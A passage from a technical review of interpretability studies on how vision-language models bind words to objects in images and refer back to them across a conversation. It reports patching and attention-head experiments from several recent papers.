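*Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) repeated the tag experiments on a VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In one example, the picture shows a green sphere and a red cube. According to the text, the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The model must answer what the sphere contains. The text never mentions a sphere, so the model has to connect the sphere's image tokens to "the green object", and that phrase to P.

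The researchers estimated tag differences for the image objects, the colour words and the items, then swapped them. The table shows accuracy measured against the original pairing.

| Tags exchanged on | Question about first object | Question about second object |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Image objects | 0% | 5% |
| Items | 5% | 0% |
| Colour words | 100% | 100% |
| Image objects and items | 100% | 95% |

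Random vectors again had no effect. The result for the colour words makes sense if "green" helped the model link the sphere to item P while reading the text, and the model no longer needed the word once the sphere and P shared a tag. The researchers also replaced the sphere's states with those of a cone from another picture. The model then favoured item P for the cone, even though the cone's colour did not match the text.

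It's less clear what the tag on the image object is. The objects always stood in the same places, so the average difference between the first and second object's states also includes any difference between those two places. Saravanan and colleagues also moved the objects' states to each other's positions in the token sequence, and the answers stayed correct. But moving the states doesn't remove any information they contain about where the objects stood, so the tag on the sphere could simply be its location.

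### Visual space as the tag

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that an object's position serves as a tag, which they call a position ID. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of several coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to complete the caption. At the final token, the model's internal states in layers 19–20 clustered by the missing shape's position, regardless of its colour or shape. In layers 23–27, they clustered by colour and shape. The model seemed to identify the object's position first, then use it to retrieve the object's features.

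They tested it with four differently coloured shapes in a 2×2 grid and a question about the colour of one of them. For each pair of places, they averaged the difference between the attention keys of objects at the two places, then used this average to swap the place information of two objects. When they did this in layers 21–28, the model's answer switched to the other object's colour 93–99% of the time, depending on the places. The swap worked far less well in earlier layers or in all layers at once. Because they defined the difference by place, this result avoids the ambiguity in the sphere and cube experiment.

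An expanded version, *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), reports that three groups of attention heads carry out the same sequence in seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. It also reports that in Qwen2-VL, the states of the caption words describing an object represented that object's place most strongly in layers 14–17. This finding bears most directly on the mugs, since it means a phrase about an object can pick up a pointer to its place without naming the place. But the caption and the words to be completed were still part of one prompt.

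### Two sources of spatial order

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, asked whether the vision encoder supplies the place information or the language model computes it from the image tokens. They used five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, and most of the detailed results are for Qwen2-VL-7B. In the simplest task, the image showed three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model had to name the colour of the square next to another one in a given direction.

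Patching the final token transferred position before colour, as expected. In layers 20–22, the copied state made the model choose the square at the source picture's position but take its colour from the target picture. From layer 23 on, the copied state transferred the source picture's colour.

Cui and colleagues then trained probes to read an object's position from the image tokens as they left the encoder and projector. The probes were almost perfect on test pictures and also worked on the empty background, where their predictions formed strips in line with the objects. To test whether the model uses these strips, the researchers swapped the left and right sides of the picture's internal states while keeping the colours in place. Swapping whole strips switched the answer to the square on the other side, but swapping only the squares' tokens didn't do so reliably. Saravanan's team had also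 found that their interventions worked best with a margin of three tokens around each object.

To see what the language model can do alone, Cui and colleagues removed the order information from the encoder's output. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square in the middle of an otherwise empty picture, and took the background tokens from a blank image. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Exchanging only the squares' tokens now switched the answer, at layers between 11 and 20. The language model had apparently built its own record of the order in the squares' tokens, though this record normally plays a secondary role.

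These results seem hard to reconcile with the 2×2 grid experiment, where changing only the objects' own keys was enough. The results possibly differ because Assouel's team changed the keys in eight consecutive layers. A patch at a single layer leaves the background intact, and the objects' tokens may recover their true position from that background in later layers. Either way, a researcher who wants to swap the two mugs' tags should include the surrounding table in the patch.

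Strengthening the encoder's place information also corrected errors on ordinary photos. On questions about left, right, above and below, adding the probes' directions to all image tokens raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 60% to 82% and corrected 54.5% of its failures. It raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 53% to 72% and corrected 40.2% of its failures. Random directions corrected 13.1% and 9.6% of the models' failures, respectively. The researchers chose the strength separately for each question, which inflates these figures, but gains remained when they chose it on other examples.

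### Training on images changes how models bind text

Learning to use pictures can also change how a model links words. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, while Qwen3-8B, the language model it was built from, scored 62.6%. To study the cause, they trained a small 12-layer model on lists that link coloured shapes to items. To find the item for a given colour, the model had to go from colour to shape and then from shape to item.

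After training on text lists of up to eight shapes, the model scored 100% on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. After further training, first on pictures of the shapes and then on a mixture of pictures and text, it averaged 69.5% on the longer text lists.

Patching experiments like those of Gur-Arieh's team showed that the model trained only on text retrieved answers in its last layer almost entirely by order number. The image-trained model relied mostly on what the words meant, which Buzeta and colleagues call symbolic binding and Gur-Arieh's team calls lexical. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its place in the token sequence is a poor guide to its identity, and the model has to link names to objects another way.

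Part of the gain came from token positions. Pictures take up many tokens, so the image-trained model was trained on a wider range of positions. When the researchers spread out the text lists with filler tokens, the text-only model reached 57.5% on longer lists and the image-trained one 83.6%. The shift also varied with the image encoder and the random starting point, so image training tends to produce it but doesn't guarantee it.

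This doesn't conflict with models using an object's location as a tag. Buzeta and colleagues measured how models look things up in text, where "positional" refers to an item's number in a list, while a position ID refers to a place in the picture.

### The mugs with two tags

If the results above carry over, the two sides of the mug photo have two place tags, which the model computes before anybody has claimed a mug. If the assistant has replied only "Nice mug!", two lookbacks would be enough to answer "what colour is mine?":

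| Step | Pointer | Where the address is | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the claim | "mine", from the question | the end of "mine is the one on the left" | tag for the left side |
| Find the colour | tag for the left side | image tokens on the left | red |

The first payload has to be at the end of the user's sentence. The state of the earlier word "mine" can't contain it, because "left" hasn't appeared yet. If the user had written "the one on the left is mine", the state of "mine" could have contained the tag.

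The predictions from this account are like those for Alice and Bob. Swapping the place tags in the photo's cached states should change the answer from red to green. Replacing the tag stored with the user's claim with the other tag should do the same, and making both changes should return the answer to red. If the answer stays red when only the photo's tags are swapped, the text states may already contain the colour.

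Reversing the order of mentions gives a harder test. If the user writes "my sister's is the one on the right, and mine is the one on the left", "mine" comes second in the text but refers to the first mug from the left. A model that carried the order from the text over to the photo would pick the second mug from the left and answer green. A model that looked up the word "mine" and followed a place tag would answer red. Both methods give red for the original sentence, so a correct answer there doesn't show which one the model used.

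### When tags get mixed up

The two mugs are also easier to confuse than a mug and a spoon, because they belong to the same class. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of this kind on 524 images with groups of three to six similar objects, such as cars or cups in a row. Each question, for example what colour the leftmost car is, was asked on its own. An answer counts as a misbinding if it gives the colour of another car in the group, but not if no car in the group has that colour.

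Most of the seven models often identified the right colours but assigned them to the wrong objects. Among the five open-weight models, the share of questions with such a misbinding ranged from 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It was 9.3% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 5.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Misbindings made up more than half of all wrong answers in five of the seven models and almost exactly half in Qwen3-VL-Plus.

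In every model, 77–85% of the misbindings came from an object next to the correct one. Most of this would happen by chance, though Xu and colleagues take it as evidence of competition between neighbours. In a row of three, the middle object can only be confused with a neighbour, and an end object has one neighbour among the two alternatives. Across the benchmark's group sizes, picking another object at random would select a neighbour about 60% of the time. Some questions also name a neighbour's colour, as in "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", so a model that repeats "red" makes a neighbour error. There is probably some extra confusion between neighbours, but much less than one would infer from the raw percentages.

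Experiments on internal states offer a partial explanation. In the caption task, Assouel and colleagues compared pictures whose objects shared colours and shapes with pictures whose objects were more distinct. The position IDs were weaker when features were shared. Accuracy was also lower, at 89% against 99% for nine objects and 59% against 79% for sixteen. For the shared-feature pictures, the researchers then replaced the final token's state at layer 18 with an average state from distinct pictures with the target in the same place. Accuracy rose to 94% for nine objects and 70% for sixteen, so strengthening the position IDs recovered about half of the loss.

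Attention may contribute to the rest. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B search for a target such as a green T. Attention went mainly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target, such as a green L or a red T. They also found that training models to write down the coordinates of objects one at a time eliminated binding errors in their tasks. If an assistant did this with the mugs, later turns could also use the written coordinates.

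### From turn 1 to turn 3

These experiments don't rule out that a tag formed in the first turn works in the third, since it would stay in the KV cache. But this would require several conditions to hold.

The tag has to be available in an early enough layer. In Qwen2-VL, words about an object represent its place most strongly in layers 14–17, and the final token represents the target's place in layers 18–21 and its features in layers 23–26. Since information passes between tokens only within a layer, the left tag must reach the user's claim before the model looks it up to answer the question, and that lookup must finish before the layers that retrieve colours. The model had enough layers for this in the caption task. "What colour is mine?" adds a step, because the model must first find the claim that identifies the mug, and it isn't known whether there are enough layers for that too.

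The tag must also stay distinct from later ones. Feng and Steinhardt found that accuracy dropped to near chance when two tag vectors were close together, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order numbers become less distinct in the middle of a long list. A chat that later discusses ten more objects could cause both problems. A second photo would have its own left side, so the tag "left" would no longer identify a single place.

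If the user later writes "sorry, mine is the one on the right", the old claim stays in the cache, so the model has two claims labelled "mine" and must prefer the newer one. Both the claim and the photo's entries must also remain in the cache. If the software has deleted the entries for the left side of the photo, even a correct tag for an object there has nothing to refer to.

To test this directly, a researcher could swap the place tag stored with the user's claim in turn 1, keep the text of the assistant's reply fixed, and ask the question in turn 3. The researcher would run the test twice, once with the reply's internal states frozen, as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, and once with the model recomputing them after the swap. If the answer changes to green both times, the model probably reads the tag directly from turn 1 when it processes the question. If the answer changes only when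 the states are recomputed, the states of "Nice mug!" must have carried the tag forward, even though those words don't identify the mug.

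## Attention heads that resolve a later mention

A tag or pointer affects the answer only if an attention head retrieves it. Suppose the user writes "mine is the red one" about the photo of the two mugs. At the word "red", the head's query matches the keys of the left mug's image tokens, and the head retrieves information from their values, perhaps the location "left".

The query, keys and values should each have a different effect when copied from another conversation. A query from "mine is the green one" would make the head attend to the mug on the right. Keys from a photo in which the mugs have changed places would do the same, because the tokens on the right would now match "red". Values from that photo would change nothing if they carry only the location, because each token's location is the same in both photos. With only two mugs, copying the query and copying the keys produce the same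 error, so a test needs more objects to tell them apart.

### Finding a panel from a word

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape. A typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers started the model's reply with "Answer:", so it had to produce the letter at the colon. They then patched states from a source run into a target run. The letters in this example are invented, but the design is theirs:

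| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | star | A |
| Source | square, E | circle, F | heart, G | star, H | heart | G |

Each possible effect of a patch leads to a different letter:

| Answer after the patch | What the patch moved |
|---|---|
| A | nothing that mattered |
| B | the request for a heart, which the model then found in the target picture |
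| C | a pointer to panel 3 |
| D | the source's layout, in which the star is in panel 4 |
| G | the finished answer |

When the researchers copied the whole residual stream at the colon, at least 99.6% of answers stayed the same for layers up to 20. When they copied it at layers 23–29, the model mostly answered from the source's panel, like C in the example. From layer 30, it gave the source's own letter. The colon therefore held a pointer for several layers before the model used it.

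To find the heads behind this pointer, they patched each of the model's 1,152 heads alone on 200 pairs of runs. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many heads to patch together, and tested the chosen sets on 500 more. Three groups stood out:

| Group | Heads and layers | Where they act | What the researchers copied | Pointer moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads | 16, layers 15–21 | the shape word | their outputs | 85.9% |
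| Relay heads | 16, mostly layers 19–23 | the colon | the values they read from the question | 87.5% |
| Gaze heads | 32, layers 19–34 | the colon | their queries | 74.0% |

The same number of random heads from the same layers moved the pointer in at most 0.1% of cases.

The binding heads match the word to the picture. Copying the queries of eight heads at the shape word moved the request in 81.0% of cases, and letting eight heads read the source's image keys moved the layout in 83.1%. Most of these were binding heads. Copying both queries and keys moved the pointer in 95.0% of cases. When the binding heads read the source's image values instead, 95.4% of answers stayed the same. The two pictures had different letters in the same places, so these heads must retrieve a location rather than a letter.

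The relay heads carry the pointer from the question to the colon. Blocking them from reading the text left only 7.8% of answers correct, while blocking random heads left 99.8%. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced only the binding heads' outputs in one run, then let the relay heads in a second, untouched run read the shape word's values from the first run. The pointer moved in 89.0% of cases, so the relay heads pass on the binding heads' output.

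The gaze heads use the pointer to read the picture. When they read the source's image values, the model gave the letter that the source image showed in the target's panel in 93.7% of cases. The heads also seem to retrieve a concept rather than a word in a particular language. In a version with coloured shapes, copying the gaze heads' outputs from a source run in another language made the model name the source's shape in the target's language in 82.0% of cases.

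These names describe functions more than separate parts of the network. Four of the 16 binding heads and four of the relay heads are also gaze heads.

The model also has another path to the answer. With the gaze heads blocked from the image, it still answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, because it had already encoded the letter at words between the shape and the colon. When the researchers blocked those words too, accuracy fell to 2.6%.

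### Longer descriptions and "it"

Most later mentions are less direct than "the star". When the question was about "the red star" and the picture also contained a red circle and a blue star, the queries at "red" carried the colour and those at "star" carried the shape. The pointer formed mainly at "star", where copying the binding heads' outputs moved it in 72.4% of cases, compared with 23.8% at "red" and 93.8% at both words.

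Another version of the question used a pronoun: "Look at the star. What letter is written in it?", followed by an instruction to answer with only the letter. Copying the binding heads' outputs at the shape word moved the pointer in only 52.0% of cases, but copying them at the following words as well raised this to 87.0%. The pointer moved in 67.0% of cases when the relay heads took the source's values only from those later words, and never moved when they took them only from the shape word.

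The model either carried the pointer forward from "star" into the later text or looked the star up again there. This is the closest the study comes to examining a later mention of an object, but the researchers didn't patch "it" separately, so the pronoun may have contributed less than the words around it.

### How written answers guide the next choice

In a second task, the strip had six panels, and the requested shape appeared in four of them. The model had to list the letters of those four panels, separated by commas. After each comma, it had to name a panel it hadn't listed yet, so its own earlier words affected what it referred to next.

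The model has to work out its progress again at each new token, using the answers already written. This works because written answers enter the network again at the first layer. The model can't instead keep one internal record and update it after every answer, because later tokens can use a result only from the layer above the one that produced it. Each update would therefore move the record up at least one layer. A record that started at layer 20 of a 36-layer model would reach the last layer after about 15 updates, leaving no layers for choosing a panel or reading a letter.

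The same limit applies to conversations. A model can't keep updating a single internal record of "the mug we're discussing" over dozens of mentions, so it must reconstruct that record from the earlier tokens in the cache.

To find out what form the progress record takes, Gandikota and colleagues used a source run that had written letters from panels 2 and 4. The target had hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 and had written nothing. They copied the state of the source's last comma into the target's colon:

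| Possible content of the comma's state | Panel the target should choose | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers written | 3 | 77.8–90.8% in layers 13–18 |
| Panels 2 and 4 done | 1 | at most 1.2% in layers 20–21 |
| Done up to panel 4 | 6 | 98.4% in layer 20, 97.6% in layer 21 |

The comma's state thus contains first a count and then, a few layers later, a place in the picture, which the researchers call the cursor. The cursor doesn't depend on the shape asked about or the letter written. In another test, both of these were different in the source, but copying the comma's state into the target still made it skip the panel that source and target had in common in 91.0% of cases.

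The model sets the cursor by linking the last letter it wrote back to that letter's panel. Suppose the hearts are in panels 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the model has written the letters from panels 1 and 3. The researchers swapped the letters of panels 3 and 4 in a second picture, then gave the binding heads at the last written letter the keys from that picture, so the letter seemed to come from panel 4. The model then skipped panel 4 and answered from panel 6 in 84.2% of cases. It never did so when the researchers used random heads instead. Largely the same heads therefore find a panel from the user's word and from a letter the model has just written.

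The model uses this link at the next comma. When the researchers blocked the comma's attention to the last written letter, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8% of cases. At the comma, the model can also locate the letter directly in the image. When the researchers blocked attention to the image from the letter alone or the comma alone, more than 90% of next answers stayed the same, but when they blocked it from both, 18.2% did.

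The model combines the cursor with a record of earlier answers, which it reads from their tokens. When the researchers wrote the first two answers for it out of order, giving the second heart's letter and then the first's, it went on to the third heart in 87.2% of lists. With only a cursor marking "done up to the first heart", it would have repeated the second. It did repeat the second in 52.8% of cases when the researchers blocked the comma from reading that heart's letter.

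The choice takes place in layers 20–25, and three searches found no small group of heads responsible for it. The choice can fail even when the record is intact. On strips of ten panels, the model sometimes skipped the correct next panel. When it did, the binding heads still attended most to the panel the model had just used, but the gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel only 25.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% when the model answered correctly.

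On ordinary photos, the model listed categories such as animals or vehicles. When the researchers blocked attention from the comma to the first name, the model repeated that name in 79.6% of lists. Blocking attention from both the name and the comma to the image had much less effect than on the strips, leaving 62.7% of next answers unchanged. This is probably because "dog" already identifies the kind of object, while a letter identifies a panel only through the image.

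The model produced each of these lists in a single reply to a single question. The tests show how its earlier words in that reply change its next choice of object, and they are the closest circuit evidence on reference across turns. In a conversation, the user might ask "and the other one?" after the assistant has described the red mug. The word "red" would still be in the cache, perhaps with its link to the left mug, but a new question would follow it instead of a comma. Nobody has tested whether the model would use that link in the same way when processing the question.

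### Pronouns in a text-only model

The list mechanism works without a picture. When Gandikota and colleagues described the panels in words, blocking the comma from the last letter still caused repeats in 72% of cases. Seven of the 16 heads that moved the cursor in this version were also binding heads in the picture task.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied pronouns in the text-only model Qwen3-1.7B. They used sentences that stop just before a pronoun, such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which the model tends to continue with "them". If "her bike" replaces "her sister", "her" is the better continuation. The researchers copied states from the bike sentences into the sister sentences and measured how much the probability of "them" changed.

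Two heads in layer 23 had the strongest effect. From the last word, they attended to both Mary and the sister when the model was about to write "them", and mainly to Mary in the bike sentences. These pronoun selection heads, as Dang and colleagues call them, appear to get information about the group from plurality formation heads in layers 15–21. The most influential plurality formation head attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but hardly to the sister in "Mary with her sister". The model was also less likely to write "them" after "with". In a third kind of head, the pronoun interpretation head, "he" attended to "John" and "her" to "Mary".

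For the selection heads, copying the keys or values at "sister" strongly lowered the probability of "them", while copying the query at the last word had no effect. The two sentences differ in who or what is with Mary but end with the same request, so copying the query didn't change what was being requested. Queries mattered a great deal in the panel task because the source and target asked for different shapes. The null result therefore doesn't mean that pronoun lookups work without queries.

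The evidence for some of the other claims is weaker. The more the selection heads attended to the second entity relative to the first, the more the model preferred "them" (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). Those figures combine the sister and bike sentences, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two sets. Dang and colleagues inferred the interpretation head's function mostly from its attention pattern. They found similar heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium, but in the task the model chooses a pronoun, while answering "what colour is mine?" requires interpreting one.

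### Learning to name objects from visual dialogue

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how such lookups develop during training. They trained 12-layer models from scratch on the photo conversations in VisDial. The image encoder had been trained without text, so the models had to learn the link between words and objects from the dialogues.

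The test measured surprisal, −log *P*, for an object's name after a question such as "what do we have here?" In a control version, the object in the picture was replaced using an image generator. During training, surprisal fell further with the original object than with the replacement, so the models learned to use the picture.

The researchers then looked for heads that carry information from the object to where the model writes the object's name. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the weight matters to the prediction. A head counts as an aggregate head if at least 70% of its image-to-text score runs from the object's patches to the token just before the name. About 34 heads met this standard by the end of training, and their average layer was 8.

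Switching those heads off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off the same number of random heads raised it to 8.11. About a third of the increase therefore comes from losing that many heads of any kind, and the rest is specific to the aggregate heads. The models were also weak. With natural logarithms, a surprisal of 7.69 means even the intact model gave the right name a probability of about 1 in 2,200.

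Although the training data were conversations, every test was a single question about an image, so the results show how a model can learn to name an object it sees, but not how it refers back to an object from an earlier turn. Wu and colleagues also found heads with similar patterns in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-size VLM, but they didn't test what those heads do.

### Choosing heads by attention or by effect

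*Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) identified heads by where they attend while a VLM describes comic strips. Steering these heads towards another region changed the description. The later panel study compared this attention-based ranking with its own gaze heads, which it had chosen by patching. To make the comparison fairer, it also ranked heads by their attention on the panel task.

| Heads | Copied queries moved the answer to the source's panel | Copied image values gave the source's letter |
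|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by patching | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| Top 32 by attention, same task | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Top 100 by attention, same task | 65.3% | 93.4% |
| Top 100 by attention, comic strips | 64.2% | 50.0% |

The first column is biased towards the patched set, because the researchers chose those heads for their effect in the same kind of query patch, though on other examples. The second column is better evidence because the researchers didn't use that test to choose the heads. On that test, it took about three times as many heads chosen by attention to match the 32 heads in the patched set.

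The 100 heads ranked highest by attention on the comic strips included 23 of the 32 heads that read the picture, but only four of the 16 relay heads, which read text, and few of the binding heads. A researcher who looked only for heads that attend to the left mug could miss those that connect "mine" to it.

Choosing heads by their effect can also be unreliable. Gandikota and colleagues also ranked heads by how much worse the answer became when they blocked each one from attending to the image. Even blocking the top 256 together changed at most 2.5% of answers, because the representations of earlier words already contained information about the letter. In a text version of their task, Wu and colleagues selected one group of heads by the same kind of gradient score, but switching it off did no more damage than switching off random heads.

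A head that matters for one question may matter little for another. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) ran models on photos and on copies with an object removed. They copied each head's output from the run on the original photo into the run on the edited one, testing object recognition and localisation separately. The two tasks shared two of their ten most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and one in InternVL-3.5. Still, switching off the recognition heads badly damaged localisation, probably because the model has to identify an object before it can locate it.

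The gaze heads from the letter task were similarly specialised. When the panels contained small drawings, copying these heads' outputs changed the answer in only 9.8% of cases, while a new search found heads that changed it in 86.1%. The heads that fetch a mug's colour may therefore differ from those that fetch the writing on it.

### Other sizes and other model families

Gandikota and colleagues repeated the search in three more sizes of Qwen3-VL. All four sizes had binding, relay and gaze heads, but the cursor was clear only in the two largest.

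| Test | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding heads moved the pointer | 86.0% | 93.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Relay heads moved the pointer | 84.5% | 95.5% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| Gaze heads moved the pointer | 63.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Copied comma moved the cursor | 22% | 53% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Binding heads linked the last letter to another panel | 10.5% | 23.5% | 84.2% | 23.0% |

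The smaller models were also worse at the list task. The 2B model gave the expected second letter in both runs for only 48.0% of pairs. The 32B model listed the letters reliably but spread the last step over more heads. In a version with one letter written, its 16 binding heads moved the next answer in 22.0% of cases, while a set of 64 heads did so in 68.0%. The rest of that set had no effect without the binding heads. Blocking the 32B model's relay heads didn't change any answers, so the model must have had other ways to carry the pointer to the colon.

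In five VLMs from other families, the researchers ran only tests that don't require a search for heads. These tests can support the claim that the models follow the same sequence of steps, but not that they have the same three groups of heads. All five models lost at least 69% of their answers when later tokens couldn't read the shape word. Copying the colon's state moved the pointer in 65.5–84.0% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3 and Pixtral. It did so in only 30.5% of cases in Gemma 3 and 38.5% in Idefics3, not far above the 25% expected from choosing a panel at random.

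LLaVA-OneVision and Idefics3 did the list task too poorly for the researchers to test them for the cursor. The cursor appeared in the other three models, including Gemma 3, where a copied comma moved the list past the source's last panel in 86% of cases. Gemma 3 may therefore keep its pointer in several tokens, so a patch to a single token would miss most of it.

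## When earlier words take the place of the image

In the panel lists, Qwen3-VL used the letters it had already written to work out which panel came next. Earlier words can also make the image unnecessary. A model can answer "what colour is mine?" from the earlier reply "The red one, got it", but that reply doesn't give the colour of the other mug.

### One fact stated, one left out

The interaction score *I* that Chen and colleagues use is easier to read with its terms rearranged:

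$$I = [L(-V,-A) - L(-A)] - [L(-V) - L(\text{full})]$$

The first bracket is the cost of losing the image when the assistant's text is missing too. The second is the cost of losing the image when the text is still there. Their difference is the part of the image's value that the text makes up for. In this invented example, the assistant has replied "The red one, got it", and the user asks about each mug's colour:

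| Answer | Full cache | No image | No assistant text | Neither | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" (stated) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0 |
| "green" (not stated) | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 − 2.2 = 0 |

Removing the image worsens the result for "red" by 2.2 without the reply, but by only 0.2 with it. For "green", removing the image worsens the result by 2.2 with or without the reply.

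On the VisDial conversations, the score was small and didn't grow steadily as the assistant said more, going from +0.164 to +0.049 to −0.115. These averages combine facts the assistant has stated with facts it hasn't. VisDial also gives the model a caption for each photo, which the model can still read when the assistant's text is blocked. The researchers therefore built a test in which they controlled what the assistant said.

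They chose 80 images with two visual facts each, after two other VLMs had checked the facts. They then wrote equally long histories in which the assistant stated one fact and left out the other, and asked about each fact separately. The test had three switches:

- **Stated or not.** The assistant's reply either contains the fact in question or doesn't.
- **Image readable during the reply.** The tokens of the reply either can or can't attend to the image.
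- **Image readable later.** The same choice applies when the model answers the later question.

The second switch tests whether tokens carry visual information that the words don't state. The tokens of "The red one, got it" might also encode the other mug's green color, but only if they can attend to the photo. If they do encode it, the model should answer a later question about the green mug better when the photo is blocked only for that question than when it is also blocked while the model reads those words.

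The researchers recomputed the model's states for every combination, which gave 24 measurements per image and 1,920 in all. The score was the margin by which the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one. They also used 160 invented words as controls. No picture can supply an invented word, so if blocking the image changes the score for one, lost visual information can't be the cause. The figures below are adjusted for this effect.

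The facts depended on the image, since blocking it at the later question lowered the margin of the right answer over the wrong one by 1.778. Stating a fact raised the margin by 3.874 when the image was blocked. If the margin uses natural logarithms, that multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 48. Stating the fact also reduced the image's contribution to the margin at the later question by 2.215 (95% interval 1.853 to 2.579), and there was a reduction for 79 of the 80 images.

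For the unstated fact, the interaction was −0.177 (−0.321 to −0.035). It should have been positive if the reply's tokens had stored a usable hidden copy of the fact, so apparently they had not. Chen and colleagues found no reliable trace of such a copy in Idefics3-8B either.

This result is evidence against the idea that the reply's states store colours the reply didn't mention, but not against the idea that they store pointers to objects in the photo. A pointer to the green mug is useless once the photo is blocked, so a test that looks for answers without the photo would miss it. The result also covers only text that came before the question. In the panel task, words that came after the request for a letter did pick up the letter from the picture.

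### Replies that the model wrote itself

In an ordinary chat, the model decides what to mention, so Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write one description of each image. They finalized the text and recorded which facts it contained before scoring any answers. Over 960 measurements, the text raised the margin for the facts it contained by 3.336 when the image was absent, and it reduced the image's later value by 2.898 (2.248 to 3.582). Both effects are close to those of the histories the researchers wrote themselves.

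In Idefics3, the text replaced 3.801 of the image's value for facts it stated and 0.258 for facts it left out. But the probability of the correct answer rose consistently only in Qwen, so the margin in Idefics3 may have grown partly because the wrong answer became less likely.

Comparing facts the model stated with facts it omitted gives weaker evidence here, because the model may have mentioned whatever was easiest to see. Comparing the same fact with and without the image avoids this problem.

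In both versions, the text was fixed before the later question, which makes the runs comparable. But a history of correct, fixed answers doesn't always help a model. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of assistants that take video and sound, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with correct ones. Later scores could improve, but not always clearly. The models soon imitated the short format of the correct answers but failed to connect those answers with the video. A model therefore doesn't necessarily use a fact that is stated earlier in the conversation.

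### Correct replies that leave out what comes next

In Osaka and colleagues' two-question counting task, the user first asks which quarter of an image contains, for example, the only red triangle, then how many blue objects are in that quarter. Each image has three coloured objects in one quarter and three in another. The whole image always has three objects of the colour asked about, while the correct quarter has none, one or two, so counting over the whole image gives a wrong answer.

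The researchers wrote three versions of the assistant's first reply:

| History | First reply | Colours for the next question |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | the correct quarter | missing |
| Attribute-stating | the quarter, with "a blue square, a red triangle, and a red square" | present |
| Shape-only | the same, with "visible" in place of each colour | missing |

The second and third histories have the same number of tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-32B then reasoned in up to 120 words before giving its count, and the researchers blocked attention to the image from a chosen point in that answer.

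Blocking barely lowered accuracy after the reply with colours, even when the question's tokens couldn't attend to the image either, but it did lower accuracy after the other two replies. The shape-only reply shows that extra text of the same length and structure isn't enough. None of the replies contained the count, so the model must have worked it out from the colours instead of copying it. InternVL3-14B also lost little accuracy after the reply with colours and more after the other two.

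Osaka and colleagues got a similar result when the user's message supplied the facts. A full list of the objects protected the model's accuracy when the image was blocked. The same list without colours did not reliably protect it, nor did unrelated text of the same length. In the two-question task, the list without colours no longer led to a loss of accuracy if blocking began after 64 tokens of the answer, perhaps because the model had already written the colours itself. InternVL3 showed the same contrast on single questions, but in the two-question task the type of description made little difference.

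They also tested this on real photos from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes. One question is about the colour of the rope a skier is holding. The photo came in an earlier turn, to which the assistant had replied only "Ready." When they had already blocked the question's tokens from the photo, also blocking the answer's tokens lowered accuracy. A full description of the photo prevented this loss, but a description without colours or an unrelated text did not.

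This is weaker evidence than the counting task, because the full description included the answer ("rope: orange"). Even without a description, blocking the answer's tokens from attending to the photo reduced performance only slightly when the question's tokens could attend to it. So letting the question's tokens attend to the photo can also make later access to it unnecessary.

### Before and after the model names the colours

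A model can also write down the needed facts partway through its answer. In the counting task after the label-only reply, Osaka and colleagues checked the first 64 tokens of each answer, then blocked the image for the rest. Among answers that had already named enough colours, 42 were correct with or without the block. Among those that had named none of the needed colours, the number of correct answers fell from 27 to 23. When the question's tokens had been blocked too, that number fell from 62 to 29.

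Answers mention the colours at different points, so the researchers then placed the block separately for each answer. The early block came just before the model wrote the first colour it needed. The late block came once the text contained the colours of both other objects in the quarter, or a complete list that implied the right count. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Could the question's tokens attend to the image? | Block before the colours | Block after the colours |
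|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| No | 29.0 | 1.4 |

Not every answer reached the later stage, but the pattern was the same among images whose answers reached both.

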